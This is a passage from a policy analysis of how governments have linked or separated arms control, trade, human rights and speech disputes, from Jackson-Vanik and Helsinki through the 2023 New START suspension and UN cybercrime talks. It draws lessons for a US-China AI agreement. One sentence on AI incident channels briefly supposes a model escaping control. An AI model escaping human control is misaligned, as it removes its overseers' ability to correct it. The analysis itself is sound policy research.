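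Emigration was only part of the reason. In *From the Journal of A.F. Dobrynin, 'Record of a Conversation'* (1974), Dobrynin recorded telling Kissinger that the legislation interfered in Soviet internal affairs, but he complained at greater length about money. A separate bill limited American export credits to $300 million over four years, which gave the Soviet government less reason to accept conditions. The Soviets had expected about $8 billion to develop Siberian oil and gas, according to JTA's *Soviet Government Cancels Trade Agreement with the U.S*.

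Jackson still defended the linkage. JTA's *Jackson Reaffirms Justification for Linking U.S.-Soviet Trade with Russian Emigration Practices* quotes his complaint that Ford now proposed to answer a Soviet "breach of good faith" with "increased largesse". He had a point, because nobody will believe a condition that is dropped as soon as the other side objects. But the alleged breach depended on Moscow having promised Jackson's number, which both Kissinger and Gromyko denied.

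Arms control talks continued despite this quarrel. Ford and Brezhnev met at Vladivostok in late November 1974, four weeks after Gromyko's letter, and agreed on the outline of a second SALT treaty. Brezhnev made significant concessions, including dropping a demand to count American weapons based in Western Europe.

### What the emigration figures show

The figures for 1970 to 1975 come from a document at the Reagan Library, those for 1979 and 1983 from the Bukovsky Archive's *Jewish emigration* (2017), and the last two from *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*, an encyclopedia article.

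| Year | Jewish emigrants | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,000 | |
| 1971 | 14,300 | |
| 1972 | 31,300 | SALT I; exit tax begins in August |
| 1973 | 34,800 | Moscow stops collecting the tax |
| 1974 | 20,200 | Congress debates the trade bill |
| 1975 | 13,209 | Amendment in force; Moscow rejects the trade agreement |
| 1979 | over 50,000 | SALT II signed; Afghanistan invaded in December |
| 1983 | about 100 a month | Arms talks break down |
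| 1990 | 213,042 | Gorbachev's reforms |
| 1991 | 179,720 | Soviet Union dissolves |

Most of the fall in emigration that led to the low figure in 1975 came before Ford signed the amendment. The number dropped by 42 percent in 1974, and the CIA's *Soviet Union Eastern Europe* (1975) reported the same percentage drop in exit permissions. Soviet leaders may have been reacting to the debate in Congress, or to something else. An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (1988) nonetheless argued that the law had failed to raise emigration and had probably caused the low rates of 1975–77 and 1980–86.

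The law also stayed the same between 1975 and 1983, while emigration quadrupled and then almost stopped, so something besides the amendment must explain most of that change. The encyclopedia article suggests that Moscow let more people leave whenever it wanted trade and other benefits, in which case the law still gave it a reason to do so. This could be right, but the emigration totals can't confirm it without separate evidence of what Moscow hoped for, because anyone could attribute a rise to hope and a fall to disappointment.

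The emigration counts are also uncertain. KGB records put emigration in 1972 at 25,523, almost a fifth below the figure in the table. They also show that only 2,840 of those emigrants had a college education, so ending the tax probably had little effect on the totals, even though it mattered to the people who would have had to pay it.

The Politburo minutes are better evidence of cause than the yearly figures, because they show Brezhnev connecting the amendment to the tax in his own words. They support the modest conclusion that Moscow made one concession in response to the threat of a trade penalty, quietly and in a form that let it deny having backed down. No comparable record shows that the finished law led to any concessions in its first years.

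### The Helsinki baskets

While Congress was debating the trade bill, 35 states were negotiating in Geneva over the future of Europe. They signed the resulting Helsinki Final Act on August 1, 1975. Diplomats had sorted the proposals into groups called baskets, and separate committees drafted each basket.

The first basket, on security, contained ten principles, including respect for existing borders, non-intervention in internal affairs and respect for human rights, along with a promise to announce military maneuvers of more than 25,000 troops three weeks in advance. The second covered trade, science and the environment. The third covered contact between people, including family visits, marriages across borders, travel and access to foreign newspapers. A short final part provided for later meetings to review how governments were carrying out their commitments.

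Although the baskets were drafted separately, every state had to accept the whole text, so Moscow could not have the paragraph on borders, which it wanted most, without the third basket, which it disliked. Dobrynin recorded Kissinger telling him in December 1974 that the American and French presidents would finish the work soon if Moscow made "at least a small gesture" on the third basket. This was the mutually beneficial kind of linkage that Tollison and Willett described.

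Moscow could make the gesture partly because the Final Act was not a legally binding treaty and its promises were loose. Governments promised to consider requests to reunite families "in a positive and humanitarian spirit", and mentioned a general right to leave only indirectly, by referring to United Nations documents on human rights. A timeline by the Jewish Women's Archive therefore overstates the text when it describes the document as recognizing freedom to emigrate as a basic right.

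In 1976 a group of Soviet dissidents in Moscow began reporting violations of the promises, and within a year one of its members, Anatoly Shcharansky, was in prison. The Bukovsky Archive's *Shcharansky's upcoming trial* (2018) reproduces the record of a Politburo session on June 22, 1978, at which Andropov briefed Brezhnev and his colleagues on the case. A court sentenced Shcharansky to thirteen years that July.

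President Jimmy Carter, who had made human rights central to his foreign policy, condemned the trial and blocked the sale of an American computer to the Soviet news agency, but he didn't suspend the arms talks. His public support for dissidents had irritated Brezhnev, and historians still argue over whether it slowed the negotiations in 1977. However, the two sides disagreed mainly about cruise missiles and the Soviet Backfire bomber. Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna in June 1979, while Shcharansky was still in prison.

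Washington and Beijing could follow Helsinki by negotiating weapons uplift from AI and political speech in separate baskets and signing them together. That would give critics of censorship a text to cite, but if neither government could sign until every basket was agreed, a dispute over speech could block the rest. Moscow accepted human-rights language in 1975 because it got recognition of Europe's postwar borders in return, and it is hard to see what Washington could offer Beijing that would be worth as much.

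### SALT II after Afghanistan

SALT II set equal ceilings on long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, with lower limits for missiles that carried several warheads. Senate approval was already in doubt when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Carter then asked the Senate to delay its vote, and it never approved the treaty.

The limits survived anyway. Carter said in 1980 that the United States would observe them as long as the Soviet Union did, and Moscow took a similar position. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against SALT II as fatally flawed, but in 1982 he promised not to undercut it if the Soviets showed equal restraint. In 1985 he retired a missile submarine, the *Sam Rayburn*, to stay within one of the limits. He abandoned this policy in 1986, citing Soviet violations of arms agreements and the growth of Soviet forces. That November, the United States exceeded one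 of the limits by equipping one more bomber with cruise missiles. By then the treaty would have expired even if the Senate had approved it.

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan stopped the ratification of SALT II, but both sides largely kept to its limits for almost seven years, even as the occupation continued and Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union fell sharply. Each government preferred some limit on the other's missiles to none. Satellites also let them count most launchers without each other's permission, although they argued about missile tests and new designs. An AI agreement would lack that advantage, because satellites cannot show whether a developer skipped a safety test.

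The limits that survived were acceptable to both sides, and neither had to reorganize its forces much to comply. A government might drop a more demanding agreement much sooner after a crisis.

### The INF Treaty and human-rights talks

The next major treaty covered intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), meaning land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Talks began in 1981. The Soviets walked out in November 1983, when new American missiles arrived in Europe, and came back in March 1985, the day after Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader.

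Reagan's officials divided their agenda with Moscow into arms control, human rights, regional conflicts and bilateral matters such as exchanges, and raised all four at each major meeting. Secretary of State George Shultz regularly gave Soviet officials lists of people who wanted to leave the country. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, one group of experts worked through the night on weapons while another discussed human rights and the other subjects.

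A link between two military subjects blocked agreement at Reykjavik. Gorbachev insisted that any deal on missiles include limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for defenses in space, and Reagan refused. In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped this condition for the INF missiles. He and Reagan signed the treaty that December, while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan and two days after roughly 250,000 people marched in Washington to demand freedom for Soviet Jews.

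The INF Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy almost 2,700 missiles and to let inspectors visit bases and watch the gates of a missile factory in each country. It contains no article on human rights, and inspectors could do their work without learning anything about the political police. Inspectors at a Chinese AI company would find it harder to avoid learning about political censorship if the company used one compliance system for both catastrophic risk and political content.

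Human rights improved in these years. Gorbachev released Shcharansky in February 1986 and let the physicist Andrei Sakharov return from internal exile that December, and emigration began to rise sharply in 1987. Reagan's persistence may have helped, but Gorbachev was also reforming the country for his own reasons, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the pressure. The sequence does show that a government can press another on human rights while negotiating over weapons.

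### Dismantling weapons in Belarus

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Belarus inherited enough missiles to make it the world's eighth-largest nuclear power, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *With Courage and Persistence*. Congress responded that year with a program named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* (2001), a report for Congress, describes how the program used American defense money to help former Soviet states transport, store and dismantle nuclear, chemical and other weapons.

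Justia's *2004 US Code* (2004) sets out the conditions on the aid. A recipient had to be committed to complying with arms control agreements, letting the United States verify the destruction of weapons, and not reusing material from them in new ones. A final condition required "observing internationally recognized human rights, including the protection of minorities". The administration had to certify each country every year, and a country that failed on human rights lost its aid even if it met every condition on weapons.

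The White House's *Safe, Secure Dismantlement (SSD) Initiatives with Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine* (1993) announced that the Secretary of State had certified Belarus for dismantlement aid, and listed early agreements that included equipment for responding to nuclear accidents. Alyaksandr Lukashenka won the presidency in 1994 and greatly expanded his powers through a disputed referendum in November 1996. In March 1997 the United States cut off $40 million in aid. According to *Report on State Department Noon Briefing, March 21* (1997), department spokesman Nicholas Burns pointed out that police had rounded up twenty demonstrators in Minsk the day before the briefing.

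The cutoff came after the most dangerous part of the job was over, because all the nuclear warheads had already gone to Russia. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nunn Lugar's Unfinished Agenda*, more than 3,300 strategic warheads had been moved out of Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine by April 1997. Burns said the cutoff would stop the elimination of nuclear infrastructure, the disposal of rocket fuel, radiation surveys of sites, and full funding for monitoring exports of nuclear and other weaponry. He said work on missile launch pads could continue because the government had already committed the money. By July, though, American officials were saying Belarus could have money for the pads if its human-rights record improved, so at least part of that work was apparently on hold too.

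The condition does not seem to have changed Lukashenka's conduct. In June 1997 he publicly accused the United States of breaking its promise to pay for dismantling the silos. The Jamestown Foundation's *U.S. Criticizes Comments by Belarusan President on Nuclear Silos* (1997) describes the American reply, and RFE/RL reported a complaint that he had not mentioned why the money stopped. In 1999 two of his leading opponents, Yury Zakharanka and Viktar Hanchar, disappeared. Repression might have been worse without the cutoff, but there is no obvious sign that it would have been.

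The penalty's failure isn't surprising. Lukashenka would have risked his hold on power by tolerating an opposition, and in return he would have received $40 million for work that mattered at least as much to Washington as to him. The United States wanted Belarus to be able to track weapons exports, and Belarusians had to live near the rocket fuel. The condition was a poor way to change Belarus, but it did keep the United States from financing a government that arrested demonstrators, and some members of Congress may have considered that enough.

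The same clause applied to Russia, which fought a brutal war in Chechnya from 1994 to 1996. Aid continued, and Russia Matters credits the program with steady support "despite acrimony in other realms". Russia still had thousands of warheads, so stopping the work there would have been far more dangerous. In practice, the United States enforced the human-rights condition where doing so did little harm to its own interests.

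The timing in Belarus was also lucky. The last nuclear missiles left in the same month as the referendum that gave Lukashenka his new powers. If he had seized those powers two years earlier, American law could have cut off the aid while the missiles were still there.

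## Arms talks suspended over Ukraine and Taiwan

In 1969 Nixon told his officials that they could not treat missiles separately from the political conflicts of the day. By 2023 Washington and Moscow had switched positions, with Washington asking to discuss nuclear weapons separately from the war in Ukraine and Moscow refusing. China suspended its own arms talks with Washington over Taiwan. Either government in a negotiation can link a subject to another dispute, because keeping the two separate requires both governments to agree. Similarly, in one version of Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, a single player could impose linkage on the whole group.

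### Why Russia suspended New START

New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each country to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. Each side could inspect the other's bases. They exchanged detailed figures on their forces twice a year, and in between they sent notices about the location and status of individual missiles and bombers. By February 2023 they had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notices.

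The United States and Russia paused inspections under the New START treaty in March 2020 because of Covid-19. In August 2022 the United States asked to resume them, and Russia declared its bases temporarily exempt. On February 21, 2023, three days before the first anniversary of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty.

The Russian Foreign Ministry published its reasons the same day. It began with the war, accusing the United States of seeking Russia's "strategic defeat", and called arms control "inseparable from the geopolitical, military and strategic reality". Several of its other reasons concerned nuclear weapons. It accused the United States of dropping more than 100 weapons from the count by renaming them or converting them in ways Russia couldn't reliably check, and of expanding its missile defenses.

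One grievance concerned both the war and the treaty. Ukraine had attacked Russian bases that the treaty covered, with American help according to the ministry, and Washington was asking to inspect those same bases. In Haas's terms this link could be substantive and not just tactical, because what inspectors learn about a bomber base might help somebody attack it. That would be a reason to close the bases until the war ended, but not to refuse talks on what should replace the treaty, which diplomats could hold in Geneva without anyone visiting a base.

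The ministry also relied on the treaty's preamble, in which both governments had committed themselves to "indivisible security" and to relations based on trust and cooperation. It argued that American hostility had destroyed that foundation and amounted to a fundamental change of circumstances. The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) calls the suspension legally invalid. Moscow would probably have found other grounds without this wording, but people drafting an AI agreement could deny a future government this argument by leaving out general promises of trust and friendship.

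### The American offer and the Russian refusal

The United States had itself broken off regular talks with Russia on nuclear stability when Russian troops invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, proposed reopening them. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan for the Arms Control Association* (Sullivan, 2023), he offered to discuss nuclear risks and a framework for the years after 2026 "rather than waiting to resolve all of our bilateral differences". He described the Cold War as an era when nations could "compartmentalize the issues of strategic stability" even if they cooperated on little else. This overstated the separation, since President Carter had asked the Senate to shelve SALT II over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

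Russian officials gave mixed answers at first. The day after the speech, Maria Zakharova, the Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman, rejected the idea. She said in the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokeswoman Maria Zakharova's answer to a media question* (2023) that separating arms control from the general political context "is not an option" and that there was no need to cite the Cold War. Two days later the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called Sullivan's remarks "important and positive". Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, promised to consider a formal proposal if one arrived, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*.

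In September 2023, Washington sent Moscow a written proposal for nuclear arms talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Rejects New Nuclear Arms Talks*. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov rejected it in January 2024. According to Reuters, he said Washington wanted to separate arms control from the war in Ukraine, and Russia could not accept this because the West was backing Ukraine.

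Russia refused to hold the talks Washington wanted but promised to keep the numerical limits, which protected Russia too. This let it punish the United States without endangering itself much.

### What continued, and what lapsed in 2026

After Putin announced the suspension, Russia's Foreign Ministry promised to respect the numerical limits on nuclear forces until the treaty expired. It also promised to keep warning the United States before launching long-range missiles, as a separate 1988 agreement requires. Mallory Stewart, the American official in charge of arms control, confirmed this understanding in remarks that NTI summarized. She added that Russia would end inspections, the twice-yearly exchange of data and the regular notices about its forces.

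In March 2023 Ryabkov confused matters by announcing that Russia had stopped all notices, including test-launch warnings, as Interfax's *All forms of New START notifications, including test launch warnings, suspended* reported. But he was answering a question about New START, which is separate from the 1988 agreement. The United States withheld its detailed data that month, according to the Arms Control Association's *World Faults Russia’s New START Suspension*, and stopped its daily notices in June. Sullivan said the United States would still warn Russia of missile launches and major exercises, and would keep to the treaty's limits as long as Russia did.

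Without inspections, the promise to keep to the limits became harder to verify. Satellite images can be used to count silos and submarines, but they don't show how many warheads each missile carries, which inspectors used to check.

In September 2025, while the war continued, Putin publicly offered to keep New START's ceilings for at least a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021. According to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026), Washington never formally replied. New START expired on February 5, 2026, and Moscow now considers both countries free to choose their next steps. If this Russian account is accurate, the ceilings lapsed after Washington did not answer an offer that set no condition about Ukraine.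 Moscow was willing to keep the limits during the war, even though it tied arms talks to the conflict.

Formal negotiations had not resumed by late November 2026. In October, Ryabkov saw no basis for a dialogue with Washington on strategic stability, according to Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026). On November 19, Putin, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen and promised that their countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", according to the declaration in Global Times' *Full text* (2026). They set no timetable and did not mention arms reductions, as Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* notes. The next day, Ryabkov said the summit might be a starting point but saw no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or with China included, according to RIA Novosti's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным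 вооружениям* (2026).

### China's suspensions over Taiwan

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. China retaliated with eight measures, listed in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). It canceled talks between regional military commanders, talks on defense policy, and meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, at which officers discuss how to avoid collisions between their ships and aircraft. It also suspended cooperation on illegal migration, criminal cases, transnational crime and narcotics, as well as talks on climate change. Climate change threatens both countries, so its inclusion shows that a shared danger does not necessarily protect talks from an unrelated dispute.

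Six months later a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Washington called it a surveillance craft, and Beijing said it was monitoring the weather. An American fighter shot it down on February 4, 2023. Ratner (2023), then the Pentagon's senior official for Asia, told the Senate that the Pentagon immediately asked for a call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, and that Beijing declined. Tan Kefei, a Chinese defense ministry spokesman, said Beijing refused because the Americans had failed to create "a proper atmosphere" for dialogue (The Washington Times, 2023).

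Relations then improved enough for American and Chinese officials to hold one round of arms control talks in Washington that November. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024* (Chinese Foreign Ministry, 2024) records Lin's announcement that China would hold off on a second round because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists four packages, worth just over $1 billion together, that the State Department had approved since the November meeting. They included $360 million of drones and loitering munitions, which circle over a target before striking it. Matthew Miller, the State Department's spokesman, replied that the Chinese decision "undermines strategic stability".

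Taiwan may have been a convenient reason for suspending the talks as well as a real one. In June 2023 Sullivan complained that Beijing would not disclose the size of its nuclear forces and showed little interest in discussing them, while it was on course for as many as 1,500 warheads by 2035. Kimmel, a former American diplomat and now a fellow at GovAI, thinks that China would rather catch up than negotiate from behind. If that is right, Beijing gave up little when it suspended the talks in July 2024, because it didn't much want them.

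China continued its maritime meetings with the US military despite the arms sales that led it to stop the nuclear consultations. The maritime meetings had resumed in April 2024, the same month that Austin spoke by video with the new Chinese defense minister, Dong Jun, according to the US Department of Defense's *Readout of Secretary of Defense Lloyd J. Austin III's Call* (2024). UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that the two militaries have held these meetings twice a year since then.

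By late 2026 contacts were frequent. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) mentions a maritime meeting in Hawaii in May, a Chinese delegation's meeting with American officers in Canada, and talks on crisis communication in Washington in early November. In Canada, General Yang Zhibin, whose command oversees the Taiwan Strait, met Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander for the region. Their meeting ended a two-year freeze in talks at that level, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*.

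Officers met again in Shanghai from November 18 to 20, while Trump and Xi were in Shenzhen. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) describes the purpose as carrying out the "consensus" between the two leaders. The meetings therefore depend at least partly on how well the leaders get along, and their return during a friendly year is poor evidence that they would survive another visit like Pelosi's. China canceled, declined or suspended contacts three times in two years, far more often than the rate of about 14 percent per round that the strong agreement in the repeated game could withstand. The comparison is rough because most of those contacts were non-binding dialogues.

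### Which exchanges survive a quarrel

| Exchange | What happened | What it takes each time |
|---|---|---|
| US–Russian numerical limits | Both governments promised to keep them until February 2026 | Restraint, but no contact |
| US–Russian launch notices | Continued under the 1988 agreement | A short message |
| US–Russian data and daily notices | Stopped in 2023 | A message about the sender's own forces |
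| US–Russian inspections | Paused in 2020, never resumed | Foreign inspectors on a base |
| US–Chinese maritime safety meetings | Canceled in 2022, resumed in 2024 | A delegation |
| US–Chinese call between defense ministers | Beijing declined it in 2023 | A minister's decision to talk |
| US–Chinese nuclear consultations | One round in 2023, suspended in 2024 | A meeting of diplomats |
| Chinese notices of missile tests | Sent voluntarily in 2024 and 2026 | A short message |

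Technical exchanges that took little effort were generally more likely to continue than visible political meetings. A government can show anger by publicly cancelling a meeting, but few people would notice if it stopped sending launch notices. China, for example, has no standing agreement with Washington to send these notices, but it gave notice of two missile tests in the Pacific, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. One test took place in September 2024, two months after Beijing suspended the nuclear consultations.

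The pattern in the table also depends on whom a notice helps, not just on how little effort it takes. New START's daily notices were as technical as the launch notices and took as little effort, but Moscow stopped them. A launch notice protects the country that sends it, because the other side might otherwise mistake a test for an attack, whereas a notice that a bomber has moved mostly helps the other side check compliance. Launch notices are therefore close to Oye's Harmony.

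That is discouraging for an AI agreement, which would need more than the exchanges that benefit the government sending the information. Russia and the United States kept to their arms limits for three years after they stopped exchanging data, and satellites partly replaced the exchanges. If Beijing or Washington stopped sharing the results of weapons-uplift tests during a quarrel, the other government would have no such substitute.

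The call that Beijing declined in 2023 is a harder case, because it needed only a few minutes on equipment that already existed. Kimmel identifies that equipment as the Defense Telephone Link, which the two governments had set up for crises, and sees a warning for any AI hotline. Wei's refusal to take the call shows that technical channels do not survive simply because they are technical. Only the equipment was technical, while speaking to Austin just after an American jet had destroyed a Chinese balloon would have been a political act. Beijing declined for the same reason it had canceled the meetings in 2022.

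Routine use might make such a refusal less likely. The United States and Russia run nuclear risk reduction centers that are staffed around the clock. Because the centers handle ordinary notices regularly, sending one more message is not a political gesture. The European Council on Foreign Relations recalls that on September 11, 2001, Washington used this system to assure the Kremlin that American defensive measures were not aimed at Russia. China has no equivalent. An AI incident channel would probably be more reliable if technical staff used it for minor reports every week than if ministers saved it for emergencies. Even then, officials would have more reason to delay a warning that a model has escaped control than a notice of a planned missile test, because the warning admits a failure.

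### The absence of speech from both disputes

Neither Moscow nor Beijing suspended talks over political speech. The Russian Foreign Ministry's complaints in February 2023 ranged from missile defense to drone attacks, and none concerned American criticism of how Russia treats dissidents. Beijing broke off talks over a visit to Taiwan, a balloon and arms sales.

Lin's July 2024 press conference allows a closer comparison, because a reporter also asked about American visa restrictions on Chinese officials whom Washington accused of repressing religious and ethnic minorities. Lin called the restrictions serious interference in China's internal affairs and announced reciprocal visa limits on American officials. When Taiwan arms sales came up later in the briefing, he confirmed that Beijing had suspended the nuclear consultations. Beijing thus answered criticism of its human-rights record with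 a penalty of the same kind and kept that dispute separate from arms control. However, a visa ban is a much smaller provocation than a billion dollars' worth of military equipment, so Beijing may have been responding to the size of the offense more than to its subject. Washington also had not made the nuclear talks depend on how China treats its critics, so the episode cannot show what Beijing would have done if it had.

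Kimmel expects that the two governments will never agree on censorship and advises Washington to deal with it outside the AI talks. But excluding a subject from an agreement doesn't prevent a government from suspending the agreement over it. Beijing suspended both the climate talks and the nuclear consultations because of Taiwan, which wasn't a subject of either.

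## Cybercrime and telecommunications treaties that met disputes over content

Governments negotiating over computer crime and telecommunications have disagreed, among other things, about what people may say online. This gave them a harder problem than the one in weapons talks, which were interrupted by disputes over Ukraine and Taiwan rather than over speech. Governments have used three drafting devices to get past the disagreement about speech. An optional protocol puts the disputed subject in a separate treaty, which a state can refuse while joining the main one. A carve-out leaves the subject to each state's own law. A closed list obliges states to punish only the offenses the treaty names.

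### Racist speech and the Budapest Convention

The Council of Europe, an intergovernmental organization best known for its human-rights court, drew up the first international treaty on computer crime. The United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa joined the negotiations, and the treaty opened for signature in Budapest in November 2001. It requires states to outlaw acts such as hacking, illegal interception and computer fraud, to give their police powers to collect electronic evidence, and to help with each other's investigations.

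Many delegations also wanted to outlaw racist propaganda online, but the drafters could not agree on the offense because some delegations objected on free-speech grounds, according to the convention's official explanatory report. In 2000 a French court had ordered Yahoo to stop people in France from reaching its auctions of Nazi memorabilia, which were legal in the United States. American law protects most racist speech. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, a 1969 Supreme Court ruling, the government may punish people for advocating violence only if they mean to cause immediate lawless action and are likely to succeed.

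Negotiators of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime left racist and xenophobic content for a separate protocol, which opened for signature in January 2003. Parties must punish the distribution of racist and xenophobic material through computers, racist threats and insults, and the denial or justification of genocide. The protocol allows some exceptions for national free-speech principles, but the US Justice Department still considered it incompatible with the Constitution, and the United States never signed it. The United States did ratify the main convention, which took effect there in 2007.

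The main convention kept one offense that depends on what a file shows, the production and distribution of child sexual abuse images. It also covers copyright infringement, but that offense depends on who may copy a work, not on what the work says. The delegations all wanted to punish child sexual abuse but disagreed about which images to cover. The article extends to images of adults who look like children and to realistic artificial images. In 2002 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an American ban on images of that kind made without real children. The convention lets states opt out of those two categories, and the United States declared that it would apply them only as far as its Constitution allowed.

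The optional protocol suited the dispute over racism because the main treaty was complete without it. Police in Ohio and Paris can trace a hacker together even if their countries disagree about Nazi memorabilia. In January 2025 the convention had 78 parties, but only 37 states had ratified the protocol, so more than half of the parties had not accepted its speech offenses. The main treaty had 82 parties by June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026).

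Russia and China did not join the Budapest Convention even though it left out racist speech. Russia, then a member of the Council of Europe, objected mainly to an article that lets police read data stored in another country if the person entitled to disclose it consents. *From Budapest to Hanoi* (Propp and Kennedy-Mayo, 2025) explains that some former colonies also thought the treaty paid too little attention to sovereignty. The convention is therefore good evidence that democracies with different speech laws can cooperate against crime, but bringing the United States and China into one treaty is harder.

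### Cybersecurity and information security

In English, "cybersecurity" usually means protecting computers, networks and data from intrusion or damage. Russian and Chinese diplomats prefer "information security", which also covers the harm that information may do to the people who read it. A critical article in a foreign newspaper could therefore be a threat to information security even if nobody had hacked a website to publish it.

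The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security group led by China and Russia, wrote the broader meaning into a treaty that China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan signed in Yekaterinburg in June 2009. The treaty's list of main threats includes information weapons, information crime and breakdowns of infrastructure, most of which a Western government could accept under other names. It also includes spreading information that harms other states' political, social and economic systems or their "spiritual, moral and cultural" environment. An annex defines information war to include the mass psychological manipulation of a population as well as attacks on computers. The parties promised to work together against all of these threats, without distinguishing attacks on infrastructure from political content.

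In 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a code of conduct at the United Nations. It would have asked states to curb information that incites terrorism, secession or extremism, or that undermines another country's stability. Western governments opposed it, and the General Assembly never adopted it.

The same disagreement had already damaged the UN's first attempt to discuss the security of information technology. A group of government experts met in 2004 and 2005 and could not agree whether to discuss the content of information or only the infrastructure that carries it. They also disagreed about military uses of the technology and finished without a report. Later groups concentrated on infrastructure, mostly left content aside, and agreed on reports in 2010, 2013 and 2015.

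The 2015 group, which had experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms. Under these, a state should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure, attack its computer emergency response teams, or let anyone use its territory for cyberattacks that break international law. A power station counts as critical infrastructure under either meaning of security, so the experts could protect it without deciding whether a newspaper article can be a threat. One norm deals with speech indirectly, by referring to UN resolutions on human rights online, but it added no new duty.

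The next group, with 25 experts, ended in June 2017 without producing a report. Its members disagreed over how the law on self-defense, countermeasures and armed conflict applies to cyber operations. Cuba's expert objected that spelling this out would help turn cyberspace into a theater of war, and Russia and China reportedly shared the objection. Michele Markoff, the American expert, complained that some participants wanted to retreat from what earlier groups had accepted. Setting content aside had made earlier agreement possible, but it did not prevent this dispute. In 2021 two new UN groups reaffirmed the 2015 norms.

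It is less clear that the norms changed anyone's behavior. In December 2015, five months after the experts agreed on them, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States and Britain later blamed Russian military intelligence. The norms covered what states should not attack, but included no way to verify compliance or penalize violations.

### Spam and human rights in Dubai

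The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telephone and radio networks, held a conference in Dubai in December 2012 to revise the 1988 International Telecommunication Regulations. That treaty dealt with how national telephone systems connect and how operators pay each other. Some governments wanted the new version to cover more of the internet. The United States and many of its allies wanted the ITU to leave the internet alone.

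In the first article, the delegates excluded "the content-related aspects of telecommunications" from the regulations. A later article asks states to try to prevent the spread of unsolicited bulk electronic messages, or spam. Supporters saw spam as a technical nuisance that clogged networks, especially in poor countries with little capacity. Terry Kramer, the head of the American delegation, argued that spam is a form of content and that rules against it would open the way to rules on political and cultural speech.

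Kramer's argument has some merit, because a filter has to examine messages, or at least their senders and volume, before it can block any. A government could describe a dissident newsletter with 100,000 subscribers as unsolicited bulk mail. But the article only calls for states to make an effort, and a government that wants to block newsletters doesn't need the ITU's permission. The United States itself has had a federal law on commercial spam since 2003. Washington was probably right that the carve-out and the spam article were in tension, but the practical danger was small.

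The delegates also argued about human rights. They accepted a preamble sentence committing states to apply the regulations in keeping with their human-rights obligations. African states then proposed another sentence recognizing states' right of access to international telecommunication services. Countries under sanctions, such as Sudan and Cuba, supported this. The United States and its allies objected to giving governments a right in a passage about the rights of people. Iran called for a vote, and the sentence passed by 77 to 33, with eight abstentions.

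The United States announced that it would not sign, and Britain, Canada and others followed. Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 did so on the last day, including Russia and China. Speech was only part of the reason for refusing, as Washington also objected to a nonbinding resolution that gave the ITU a role in the internet's development. Refusing also caused little disruption, since the 1988 regulations still applied to countries that stayed out and international calls continued to connect.

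### The offenses that the UN Convention against Cybercrime left out

Russia circulated its own draft cybercrime treaty at the UN in 2017. Two years later the General Assembly voted 79 to 60 to begin negotiations. The United States, which had promoted the Budapest Convention as the global model, opposed the resolution but took part in the talks once they went ahead, according to EU Cyber Direct.

Just Security's *Opening Stages in UN Cybercrime Treaty Talks Reflect Human Rights Risks* points out that the first working session of the talks was under way in early 2022 on the day the General Assembly opened its emergency session on the invasion of Ukraine. Russia and the West kept negotiating the treaty through more than two years of war. Russian diplomats were still working on it in January 2024, when Lavrov rejected nuclear talks. Moscow wanted the treaty, and it was willing to separate issues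 when that served its purposes.

A November 2022 draft of the cybercrime treaty contained nearly 30 crimes. Four of its articles covered calls for subversive or armed activities, extremism, the denial or justification of genocide, and terrorism. In its *Submission of the Office of the United Nations High Commissioner* (2023), the UN's human rights office (OHCHR) asked negotiators to remove all four. It found the wording so broad that it could cover criticism of a government, news reporting and political campaigning. The articles on subversion, extremism and terrorism did not require prosecutors to prove intent.

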